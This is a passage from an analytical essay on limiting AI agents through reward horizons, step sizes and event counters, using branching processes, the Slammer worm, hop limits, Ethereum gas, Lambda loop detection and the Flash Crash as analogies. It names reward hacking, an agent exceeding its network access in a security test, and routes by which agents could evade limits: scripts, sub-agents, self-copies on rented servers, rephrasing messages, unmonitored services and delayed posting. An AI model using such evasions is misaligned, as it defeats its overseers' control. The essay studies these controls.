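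### How large may a step be?

Whether a hack takes one step or several depends on how the designer divides the agent's work into steps. If the agent in the programming experiment had written its tests and its program in one message, for a single combined reward, the hack would have fitted into one step, and MONA would have reinforced it just as ordinary training did.

Farquhar and colleagues say that a step is bounded by a reward or by a response from the environment that the policy could take into account. They suggest a turn of dialogue or an HTTP call (a single request to a web server) as natural sizes, but these can be very different for the same agent. Suppose an agent writes a script that sends 200 requests, using each response to choose the next. This is 200 steps if a step is an HTTP call, but only one if a step is a turn. The definition also gives one step, because the policy sees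 nothing until the script has finished. An agent that can write programs can therefore take decisions that would have been spread over many steps and put them in one step, where MONA doesn't separate them.

A step can also be much longer than a turn. In another experiment by the same team, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each auction counted as one step, however many rounds of bidding it took. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning for almost nothing, which pays off only over several auctions. The agents tried this, and some used their opening bids to signal how much they could afford, starting at 0.0001 if they could pay a lot and at 0.01 if they couldn't. But they never settled on taking turns, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

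According to Lindner, developers who train chatbots on human feedback already do something close to MONA, because they usually optimise one response at a time. For agents that work longer, he suggests that an overseer might let the agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

Longer steps let the agent find better strategies without the overseer's help, but they leave more room for hacks. Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Lindner recommends the largest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from.

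These conditions limit what an agent can bring about between two evaluations, and that limit determines how many seconds or actions a step may include. A designer who follows them would therefore have to shorten the step whenever the agent or its surroundings speed up.

Camera Dropbox suggests how the safe size varies. In one version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent began to hack. A designer who knew how many steps the easiest hack took could set the horizon just below that number. In practice, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, nobody knows that number, so designers have to estimate it cautiously.

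The estimate becomes harder as agents improve, because a more capable agent may need fewer steps for the same hack. Farquhar and colleagues write that a safe step may be long for a weak agent, but that the need for short steps may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, though how severe is uncertain. Lindner proposes combining an analysis of how an agent could cause harm within a given time with tests of how well overseers judge steps of different lengths. The analysis has to cover everything a step can set off, including a cascade that ends before the overseer scores the action that started it.

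## Does a limit on actions still mean anything when one action starts a cascade?

Suppose an agent sends a message to one person, and everyone who receives it forwards it to two others on average. After 30 rounds of forwarding, people have received the message about two billion times, but the agent has acted only once. A limit on the agent's actions caps how many such cascades it can start, but not how large each one becomes, which depends on how many further events each event causes.

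### How large a cascade becomes

The standard model of such a chain is a *branching process*, in which each event causes a random number of further events, independently of the others. The same model describes family names passing from parents to children and neutrons multiplying in a nuclear reactor.

Let R be the average number of further events that one event causes. (This R has nothing to do with the rewards R₁, R₂ and so on.) The agent's action produces the first event, generation 0. That event causes R others on average, which form generation 1. Each of these again causes R others, so generation 2 has R² events on average and generation n has Rⁿ. If R is below 1, the expected total is

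1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The lecture notes *Random Graphs and Complex Networks* state both results as theorems. The same sum, with γ in place of R, gives the effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. A designer chooses γ, but R depends on the world in which the agent acts.

| R | Expected events by generation 30 | Expected total if nobody intervenes | Actions by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 10 | 1 |
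| 0.99 | 27 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 31 | No finite value | 1 |
| 2 | About 2.1 billion | No finite value | 1 |

At one generation a second, 30 generations take half a minute. When R is close to 1, a small increase in R greatly increases the total. If people forward messages 10% more often, so that R rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the expected total grows tenfold.

These are averages, and individual cascades vary widely. Suppose the number of further events that each event directly triggers follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts that vary by chance. With R = 0.9, about 41% of cascades stop after the first event, while a few run to a hundred events or more. The standard deviation is 30, three times the average. With R = 0.99, it is about 1,000, ten times the average.

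At exactly R = 1, a cascade of this kind is certain to die out eventually, although its expected total size is infinite. *Branching Processes and Their Applications in the Analysis of Tree Structures* notes that the expected size of each generation still stays constant. Most cascades end early, but a few grow large enough to keep the average at one event per generation. About one cascade in 1,250 reaches a million events, according to an approximation in *Random Graphs and Complex Networks*.

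If R is slightly above 1, trials can mislead a designer. With R = 1.1, about 82% of cascades die out by themselves, after an average of 11 events. A theorem in the lecture notes implies that these look exactly like cascades with an R of about 0.91. The other 18% keep growing. A designer who started five trial cascades would have a 38% chance of seeing all of them die out, and could then easily conclude that R was safely below 1.

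### A cascade that outran its observers

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without further help from the person who released it. The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and infected at least 75,000.

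Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings. At Slammer's initial rate, that would have taken less than two and a half minutes, but growth slowed after about three minutes because parts of the network had no capacity left for the worm's traffic. Slammer still finished spreading within an hour. An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled about every 37 minutes in 2001, so it roughly tripled in an hour and would have taken about 10 hours to double 16 times.

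Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest blocking came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. They concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

The simple model assumes that R stays the same, but in a real cascade R falls as there are fewer things left to affect. As Slammer infected more machines, each copy of the worm found fewer new ones. When R starts above 1, the final size therefore depends mainly on how many machines, people or accounts the cascade can reach.

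On a much smaller scale, an AI model published a software package during a security test in 2026, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

### What an action budget still does

If R is below 1 and the cascades don't feed each other, an agent that may take N actions causes at most

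N / (1 − R)

events on average. With ten actions and R = 0.9, that is 100 events. If R rises to 0.99, it is 1,000, and the designer would have to cut the budget from ten actions to one to get back to 100. So an action budget is still useful when R is below 1, but the designer has to know R to say what the budget limits.

When R is 1 or more, even a single action has an infinite expected total. A smaller budget then reduces the chance that a large cascade starts, but not the size of the cascade. Suppose one action in 10,000 accidentally sets off a runaway cascade. An agent that takes 100 such actions has about a 1% chance of starting one, while an agent that takes 10,000 has about a 63% chance.

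### When one step launches other agents

An agent built on a language model can start a cascade of agents. In many systems, a main agent divides a task among *sub-agents*, each with its own model calls, tools and step count. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains agents to do research this way. Its main agent can launch several sub-agents at once with a single call, which counts as only one of the main agent's steps.

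Suppose a main agent takes ten steps, one of which launches 20 sub-agents. Nineteen of them take 30 steps each, and one takes 50.

| What the designer counts | Steps |
|---|---|
| Steps of the main agent | 10 |
| Steps along the longest chain | 60 |
| Steps of all agents together | 630 |

*From Delegation to Coordination* uses a count like the one in the middle row, which it calls *critical steps*. For each launch, it counts only the steps of the sub-agent that takes the most, because the others run at the same time. This is a reasonable measure of how long the main agent waits, though the paper notes that it ignores differences in tool speed and competition for computing resources. But it doesn't measure how much work the agents do in total. Launching 200 sub-agents instead of 20 would leave the critical steps at 60 if none of them took more than 50 steps, while the total could be about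 ten times as large.

The number of agents is also an imperfect measure. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well language models direct groups of sub-agents. It records the average number of sub-agents running at once and how much time the group saves over doing the same work one piece at a time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but didn't save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Some agents in a large group may be waiting or repeating each other's work.

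Counting only the main agent's steps also gives it a reason to delegate. A per-step discount favours long actions, and the agent can launch a sub-agent and wait for its result in a single step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 20 steps away is worth about 0.12, but delegating those steps raises its value to 0.9.

Some training methods reward delegation directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the reward that Kimi's developers used for a main agent:

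reward = task result + λ₁ · speed-up + λ₂ · completion

The speed-up term rewards finishing sooner than a system that does everything in sequence, and the completion term rewards having all sub-agents finish. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the task result counts. Otherwise, the main agent could collect the extra rewards by launching sub-agents the task doesn't need. The developers haven't published enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

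If sub-agents can launch other sub-agents, the agents form a branching process, and R is the average number that each one launches. Suppose each agent may take 40 turns and launches three others. After five further generations there are 364 agents, which can take a total of 14,560 turns without any agent exceeding its own limit. Even if each agent launches exactly one successor before its turns run out, the chain never ends.

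A designer can prevent this by giving the whole family of agents a single budget of 40 turns, or by not letting sub-agents launch others. Both measures work only if every launch goes through software the designer controls. If an agent can rent a server and start a copy of itself there, the budget doesn't cover the copy. Farquhar and colleagues make a related argument about developers who fix reward hacking as they discover it. Once models seem able to copy themselves, these developers should assume that they won't be able to detect or correct some important kinds of reward hacking, perhaps because the agents are spread too widely.

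### A cascade that pays off after the horizon

A cap on actions limits how often an agent can start a cascade. A short reward horizon can remove the agent's reason to start one, depending on when the cascade produces reward. The two cases that follow are thought experiments with invented numbers.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each unit it sells. It can answer a customer's question, which sells one unit immediately, or post a message that sells nothing at first but spreads from reader to reader and sells a million units 50 steps later. With a hard cutoff after ten steps, the message is worth nothing to the agent and the answer is worth 1, so it answers the customer.

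A discount is much weaker than a cutoff here. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away has a weight of about 0.005, so the million sales are worth about 5,150, and the agent posts the message. More generally, if each generation takes one step and each event brings a reward of 1, generation n contributes

γⁿRⁿ = (γR)ⁿ

to the expected discounted return. The sum is finite only if γR is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a cascade with an R above about 1.01 grows faster than the discount shrinks its rewards. The more distant generations then matter most to the agent, until the cascade runs out of readers.

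With a hard cutoff, training gives the agent no reason to start a cascade for its later rewards, but the agent may still start one for another reason. If the message also sells two units immediately, it beats the answer by 2 to 1, so the agent posts it. The message then spreads as far as it would have if the agent had posted it for the later rewards.

The cutoff also removes a reason for caution. Suppose the message spreads a false claim about the product, and 50 steps later customers return a million units, each of which reduces the agent's reward by 1. An agent that counted all its rewards would avoid posting the message. An agent with a ten-step cutoff ignores the returns and posts it for the two immediate sales. A short horizon therefore keeps the agent from learning either to pursue distant gains or to avoid distant harm. Someone else has to prevent that harm, such as an overseer who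 takes the returns into account when giving approval.

### A cascade that ends within one step

Suppose the agent posts a message and, 30 seconds later, receives its next observation and a reward of 1 for every person the message has reached. With γ = 0, only this reward counts. Its size depends on how quickly people, or the AI assistants that read messages for them, pass the message on.

| Time per generation | Generations in one step | Expected events if R = 0.9 | Expected events if R = 2 |
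|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 3.4 | 15 |
| 3 seconds | 10 | 6.9 | 2,047 |
| 1 second | 30 | 9.6 | About 2.1 billion |

In every row, the agent takes one action, the step lasts 30 seconds, and γ is 0. If R is 2, forwarding messages ten times faster raises the reward from 15 to about two billion. Training with a one-step horizon then reinforces the message for the entire cascade. If R is 0.9, faster forwarding only ends the cascade sooner, and the expected total never exceeds 10. A 30-second limit would include just as much reward as the one-step limit.

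A one-step horizon makes fast cascades more attractive than slow ones. If two messages would each reach a million people, but one takes 20 seconds and the other takes a day, the agent gets the full reward only for the faster one. Training would so favour the cascade that leaves people the least time to stop it. The agent may also be able to prolong the step by running a command that waits six hours before returning a result. The slower message may then reach a quarter or more of its readers within the same step.

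Many cascades fall between the two cases, with some events inside the step and the rest after it. The agent is then rewarded only for the early events. But if those events bring more reward than the alternatives, the agent starts the cascade and the later events follow anyway.

### How defenders of short horizons can reply

The MONA and BoMAI proposals suggest three replies, although applying them to cascades is partly an extrapolation.

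One way to reduce the problem is to make the steps shorter. If the agent in the last example receives an observation and a reward after one second instead of 30, the reward covers only the message and one generation of forwarding. With R = 2, that is 3 events instead of two billion. Most of the cascade now lies beyond the horizon, so the agent has little to gain from starting it.

This reply assumes that the designer can keep the step shorter than the cascade as the world speeds up, and that a single action can't do too much. Farquhar and colleagues want each step to be safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm, but the designer can't divide an action like posting a message into smaller steps. If a single post can start a runaway cascade, no step size meets their condition. They suspect that a plan with many steps is usually harder to evaluate than a single step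 of the same length, because the plan can branch at every response. But they add that very long or very consequential single steps are also hard to evaluate, and an action that starts a cascade can be very consequential even if it takes only a moment.

The designer could instead forbid actions that might start a cascade. Farquhar and colleagues consider it sensible to restrict agents to low-risk actions, such as by preventing an agent that uses a computer from permanently deleting files. But they think this works only in fairly well-understood environments, where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to bring about any particular result. For example, an agent that can't post a message may be able to send an email that leads someone else to post it.

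Smaller steps also don't give an overseer more time to intervene. Outside a simulator, the message keeps spreading while the overseer thinks. To stop the cascade, the overseer would have to check the action before the agent carries it out, so the agent could act only as fast as the overseer can check.

Another reply is to reward the agent based on whether its action looked sensible, regardless of how many people the message reached, so that a cascade that ends within the step earns nothing extra. But in MONA, the agent's objective is R₁ + U₁, and only the approval U₁ is independent of the outcome. If the immediate reward R₁ depends on how far the message has spread by the end of the step, the agent still has an incentive to make it spread. The designer would have to remove the outcome from R₁ as well. Farquhar and colleagues mention an earlier proposal for content recommendation that can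 be seen as MONA without reward from the environment.

Even then, the overseer has to recognise actions that start harmful cascades, which can require a very accurate estimate of R. An overseer who thinks R is 0.9 expects 10 events on average, but the average is 100 if R is really 0.99. If R is 1.1, the cascade may not stop until it runs out of readers. An overseer who underestimates R might approve the message in good faith, and training would then reinforce posting it.

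The remaining reply is to seal the environment, as in the BoMAI proposal, so that no cascade, however fast, can begin outside until all the agent's rewards are final. Unlike smaller steps or approval, a sealed room also contains accidents while the door is closed.

This reply holds only if the barrier is complete, and designers can be wrong about that. In the 2026 security test, the model had no internet access according to the prompt, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The reply also requires that the agent can do useful work inside the room, which rules out agents that answer customers or post messages. And people eventually carry the agent's results outside, where a persuasive text can spread as far as any other message. To still apply then, a limit would have to be attached to the text and its copies, for example as a counter that each copy passes on.

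## Can the limit be placed on events in the world instead of on the agent's actions?

The Internet already uses a counter that travels with each message. Computers send data in packets, and machines called routers pass each packet from one to the next until it reaches its destination. If two routers each wrongly list the other as closer to the destination, they can pass a packet back and forth forever. To end such loops, the sender writes a number into every packet. Each router lowers the number before forwarding the packet, and discards the packet once it reaches zero.

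### From seconds to hops

Postel (1981), in *Internet Protocol*, called this number Time to Live and measured it in seconds, up to a maximum of 255. But he also required every router to subtract at least 1, however quickly it handled the packet. Routers usually need far less than a second, so in practice the number counts routers. A later router standard, which appears in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time to Live (TTL)*, calls it "effectively a hop count limit", where a hop is one passage from a machine to the next.

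The field was originally meant to end routing loops and to limit how long data could linger in the network, according to the standard for host computers in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time-to-Live*. A count of hops ends loops but does not limit time. At most 64 routers handle a packet with a starting value of 64. The packet is gone in less than a tenth of a second if each router holds it for a millisecond, but it could last more than ten hours if each held it for ten minutes.

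IPv6, the newer version of the protocol, renamed the field Hop Limit, and each router subtracts exactly 1 from it. Deering and Hinden (2017) explain in *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* that IPv6 doesn't require machines to enforce a maximum packet lifetime, and that very few implementations of the older version, if any, ever did. They advise designers who need old packets to disappear after a certain time to build their own check.

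Engineers can choose a sensible hop limit because they know roughly how long a legitimate path is. *Time to Live*, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, recommends a limit of about twice the longest path a packet might need. At the time, packets crossing the United States often passed through 15 to 20 routers, so it argued for a default above 40 and gave 64 as a common value. Nobody has a comparable figure for the useful effects of an AI agent.

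A hop limit restricts how far one packet travels, but not what the machine that receives it does next. The packets that spread the Slammer worm carried hop limits like any others, but these gave no protection because every infected machine sent out new packets, each with a full hop count.

### Depth and total

A hop limit bounds the depth of a cascade, which is the length of its longest chain. If each event causes at most b others and every chain ends after h hops, the branching arithmetic for cascades gives a total of at most

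1 + b + b² + … + bʰ = (b^(h+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

events, for any b greater than 1. If b is 1, the total is h + 1.

| Hop limit h | Most events if b = 1 | Most events if b = 2 | Most events if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 6 | 63 | 111,111 |
| 16 | 17 | 131,071 | About 11 million billion |

A limit of 16 hops is strict if the chain never branches, but it barely constrains a chain that branches tenfold at each hop. Without a cap on the branching factor b, a hop limit doesn't bound the total, because a sender with a million addresses can reach a million people in one hop.

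The total grows this way because each branch gets its own copy of the counter. In Postel's protocol, when a packet is too large for the next network, the router splits it in two and copies the header, including the counter, into both parts. A packet with 10 hops left becomes two packets with 10 hops left each. The number of parts is still limited, because they divide a fixed amount of data. A packet holds at most 65,535 bytes, and routers can cut it only at multiples of 8 bytes, so it can yield at most about 8,200 parts.

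A designer can similarly bound the total of any cascade by giving it a fixed supply of something that every event uses up. Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly run programs and keep a shared record of the results, does this with a unit called *gas*. The sender of a transaction sets the most gas it may use. Each operation uses a listed amount, and if one program calls another, which calls several more, they all draw on the original transaction's gas. When a call runs out, the computers stop it and undo its changes, but the sender still pays for the gas.

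If a cascade starts with a budget of G and every event uses at least c, then at most G/c events can happen, however many others each event tries to cause. Suppose a transaction has 1,000,000 units of gas and each call uses at least 10,000. It can make at most 100 calls, whether they form one long chain or a wide tree. If every call made two more, the cascade would run out of gas in generation 6. A hop limit of 16 would allow the same cascade to reach 131,071 calls.

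Ethereum runs the calls within a transaction one after another, so one meter is enough. Copies of a message that spread through many places at once can't all share one meter without waiting for it. A sender could instead divide the budget. A message with a budget of 100 would use 1 for itself and pass 50 to one copy and 49 to the other. The total could never exceed 100, but if nobody forwarded a copy, its remaining share would go unused.

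Gas measures computation, so the amount a transaction uses is a poor measure of its consequences. A simple payment of one dollar uses as much gas as a payment of a million dollars. The gas budget also covers only one transaction. If a trading program responds with another transaction, that transaction has its own budget, so the cascade continues.

### A loop that ends after sixteen rounds

Lambda, a service from Amazon Web Services, runs a customer's program each time a certain event happens, such as the arrival of a message in a queue. A customer can easily create an endless loop by mistake. If the program writes its result to the queue that triggers it, the result starts the program again, and the customer pays for every run.

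AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* describes how Lambda stops a program that keeps triggering itself. Every supported event carries a hidden count of how often it has already invoked the program. The AWS software that the program uses to send the event on raises this count. After about 16 runs in the same chain, Lambda blocks the next one, but other events can still trigger the program.

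The refusal is automatic, which matters because the warning to the customer can take up to three and a half hours to arrive. If each run of the program takes a tenth of a second, the loop reaches 16 runs in under two seconds. If the customer had to stop the loop by hand, they could have to pay for more than 100,000 runs before the warning arrived.

The count apparently limits the length of each chain of runs, not the total number of runs, since it is passed along with each event. If a program sent two messages on every run and each carried its own count, the program could run 65,535 times by the time every branch reached its sixteenth run. AWS also limits how many programs a customer can run at once, and warns that a loop can use up this whole allowance.

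The safeguard does not detect loops that pass through DynamoDB, an AWS database, or loops whose program uses an outdated version of the supplied software. AWS therefore recommends separate alarms for unusual activity and unexpected bills. Detection is on by default, but customers who want a loop can switch it off. The feature has covered all commercial AWS regions since 31 August 2026, according to AWS (2026).

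Hop limits, gas and loop detection work only if every event carries the counter or deducts from it, and the next event needs a platform that can stop it. A router can drop a packet, an Ethereum computer can halt a call, and Lambda can keep a program from running. The camera in Camera Dropbox only detected the event, so an agent could block the camera and carry on.

The platform must also be outside the agent's control. An agent that ran its own router could restore the count of every packet that passed through it. Even without a router, it could copy a packet's contents into a new packet, which would start with the full count.

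### A program that sold faster in a busier market

A rule can refer to events in the world without being able to stop them. A selling program that followed such a rule played a central role in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes.

A large investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The investor used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US financial regulators, the CFTC and SEC. The commissions themselves took no view on the findings. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote the report at length in *The Flash Crash*, and the regulators partly relied on their early analysis.

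Such a rule keeps a large order from becoming too big a share of the market. It also sets the program's pace by trading volume, which is a count of events in the world. If the program and other traders together trade 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program may sell 900 in the next. If they trade 80,000, it may sell 7,200.

During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., or roughly 2,600 a minute. At an eighth of that pace, the whole order would have taken nearly four hours, instead of the roughly 20 minutes reported in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

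The program's own sales also counted as volume. Let B be the number of contracts that would change hands each minute without the program, and let m be the number that change hands because of each contract it sells, including that sale itself. If the program keeps exactly to 9%, the volume V settles where V = B + 0.09mV, which gives

V = B / (1 − 0.09m)

If each sale leads to no others (m = 1), volume rises by about 10%. If m is 5, it rises by 82%, and if m is 10, it grows to ten times B. Above an m of about 11.1, volume keeps growing until the program has sold everything or something else stops it.

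This simple model assumes that B and m stay constant, which they surely didn't on that day. Under this model, feedback alone could explain an eightfold rise only if each contract the program sold led to almost nine further trades. Other traders were also selling heavily, so the feedback probably explains only part of the rise.

Volume is also a poor measure of how much the market can absorb. If a trader buys a contract from the program and sells it to someone else a second later, volume rises by two although only one contract has a new owner. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade extremely fast, were especially likely to buy and sell quickly at the same price. In the later journal version, the researchers add that the combined net holdings of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts over four days, so these intermediaries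 could add a great deal to volume without being able to hold anything near 75,000 contracts.

### Five seconds without trades

By 2:45:28 p.m. the E-mini had fallen 5.1%. Buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.

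The safeguard responds to *stop orders*, which sell a contract once its price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order. If a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, the exchange halts trading before the chain can run. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then reopened with an auction. Prices stabilised, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

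The exchange could stop the chain because every E-mini trade passed through its computers. It used a price as the trigger, so nobody had to decide how many trades were too many. But the exchange had no power over other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some of them after the E-mini had begun to recover.

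The recovery came right after the pause, but one case isn't enough to show that the pause caused it, since buyers might have returned anyway. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues still recommend using short pauses more, because pauses give traders time to offer new orders instead of racing to trade first.

### Did the order cause the crash?

The regulators' staffs presented the order as the start of the crash. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) takes their report to mean that selling raised volume, which made the program sell faster. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two regulators, was more cautious. He wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe, high volatility and a shortage of buyers before the order began.

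The media identified the seller as the fund company Waddell & Reed. The company denied that its trades were disruptive in a statement included in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. It believed it was one of about 250 firms trading the E-mini during the sell-off, and it argued that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily.

Researchers also disagree about how the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argues that the program never submitted orders that could trade immediately against waiting buyers. If so, it waited for buyers, which should push prices down less. But Menkveld and Yueshen, in a 2016 study cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. They also argue that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and a fund that tracks the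 same index may have broken down. In 2015, US prosecutors charged another trader, Navinder Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation, according to Encyclopedia.pub's account of the crash.

The regulators' figures, reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, offer some support for their account of the fall. Up to 2:45, traders reducing their positions had sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those building positions had bought about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, the sellers would have sold only about 45,000, fewer than the buyers bought. This comparison is rough, since other traders would have acted differently without the program.

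The program kept selling as prices rose over the six minutes to 2:51. If it sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in that time, it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, so its pace alone can't explain which way prices moved.

Whether or not the order caused the crash, the rule failed to limit the program's speed. As the market became busier, for whatever reason, the program was free to sell faster. A similar rule might allow an AI agent one action for every hundred events around it. If those events came a hundred times faster, the agent could act a hundred times faster, when people had least time to respond.

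### What counts as one event?

The sale of the E-mini contracts can be counted as one order, as 75,000 contracts, or as some number of trades in between. Each trade also involved several messages between computers. A limit of 1,000 events would have allowed the whole sale if the order counted as one event, but would have stopped it after 1.3% of the contracts if each contract counted as one.

Describing the same events in finer detail raises the count without changing anything in the world. If a designer discounts rewards per event, the finer description also reduces the weight of a delayed reward, just as counting in tokens instead of turns does.

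Engineers avoid this problem by building the unit into the system. A hop is whatever makes a router subtract 1, and AWS controls when a Lambda run starts and ends. Gas also accounts for size, since larger operations use more of it. A designer could try to assign similar weights to an agent's effects, so that an email to one person counts as 1 and a post to a million followers counts as a million.

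But the list would have to cover things that have no obvious size, such as a rumour, a new law or a change in someone's opinion. Whoever writes the list would also have to predict how far a post will spread, so the list would be an estimate of impact, with the same weaknesses as an overseer's approval.

### Who keeps the count?

In an open world, most events don't pass through any platform that could count them. Suppose an agent posts investment advice, and a reader sells her shares after seeing both the post and a news report. To decide whether the sale belongs to the agent's cascade, someone would have to know whether she would have sold without the post. Counting every sale that followed the post would let unrelated trades use up the limit, while counting only sales that the post alone caused would leave out this one and perhaps most of the others.

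Rephrasing a message erases its lineage. When an AI assistant summarises a post for its user, the summary is a new text, and its count starts from zero unless the assistant copies the counter across. The Slammer worm escaped the hop limit in the same way. Companies that run AI agents could agree to attach a counter to messages between agents and to refuse any message whose count had run out. This would cover agents on their platforms, but a person could still copy the text into an email.

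The count also has to be current. If a cascade doubles every second and reports of events take ten seconds to arrive, the true total is about a thousand times the reported one, so a limit of 1,000 events would take effect after roughly a million. Routers and Lambda don't have to wait for reports because they check the counter carried by each event before the next one happens.

### Incentives to change the count

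An agent that does better by staying under an event limit has reason to get the same effects with fewer counted events. If each email counts as one event, it can write to a mailing list with a million members instead of to each member. It can route a chain of events through a service that nobody monitors, much as loops through DynamoDB escape Lambda's detection. If the overseer counts events for an hour after each action, the agent can schedule its message for the sixty-first minute.

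A reward horizon counted in events also gives the agent a reason to speed up or slow down those events. Suppose an agent trades in a market with 100 trades a minute, and its designer counts only rewards that arrive within the next 1,000 trades, or about ten minutes. If a penalty is due in five minutes, the agent can push it beyond the horizon by first making more than 500 tiny trades of its own. If a large reward is due in fifteen minutes, after about 1,500 trades at the normal rate, the agent can bring it within the horizon by preventing a third of them.

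With a horizon in steps, an agent can manipulate the count only through its own actions. A horizon in events gives it a reason to speed up or suppress other people's activity. In the terms Farquhar and colleagues use for MONA, the agent has a control incentive on everything that moves the counter. A designer could remove this incentive by counting only events the agent can't influence, but the count would then be little more than an independent clock and would no longer reflect the agent's own effects.

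### How long does a count last?

An event limit has one clear advantage over a time limit. As AI speeds up the world, more happens in an hour, but a limit of 10,000 events allows no more than it did before, as long as the events are of the same kind.

The length of time a limit on events lasts can vary enormously, though. The selling program's pace implies that roughly 29,000 E-mini contracts traded each minute during the fall, so an agent with a horizon of 10,000 contracts would have looked ahead about 20 seconds. On a village noticeboard with five new notices a day, a horizon of 10,000 notices would last about five and a half years.

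Even a small total is difficult for people to oversee if the events happen quickly. If an agent may cause 10,000 events and they happen within 20 seconds, nobody can examine the first thousand before the last thousand arrive. If the events can be spread over a long time, the agent is free to wait, and its overseers may forget about it or change their minds before the count runs out.

A designer could combine the two units and end the agent's permission after 10,000 events or one hour, whichever came first. The event limit would apply in the market and the time limit in the village, but someone would have to enforce both. Postel's original rule combined units in a similar way, since a packet lost at least one unit at every router and more if it waited for several seconds. Implementers kept the hop count and mostly ignored the seconds, perhaps because a router can subtract 1 without measuring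 anything.

The table sets the four units side by side, with separate rows for the depth and the total of a cascade.

| Unit | What a limit in this unit bounds | Who can enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | How long the agent may act, or how far ahead in clock time its rewards count | Anyone outside the agent with a clock and the power to stop it or close its rewards | More happens each second as the world speeds up, and programs the agent started may keep running |
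| Steps | How many decisions the agent makes, or how many decisions ahead its rewards count | The software that carries out its actions, or the designer of the training algorithm | Longer actions, scripts and sub-agents fit more into a step, and cascades need no further steps |
| Episodes | Which rewards can reinforce an action | The designers of the training process, if no selection or outside effect crosses the boundary | Effects carry over into later rewards, or the trained model has goals beyond the episode |
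| Events, by depth | The length of each chain | A platform that handles every event and can refuse the next | Chains branch, and a copied message starts a new count |
| Events, in total | The number of events in the whole cascade | A platform that keeps one budget or divides it among the branches | Events happen elsewhere, or one event with large consequences counts as little as a trivial one |
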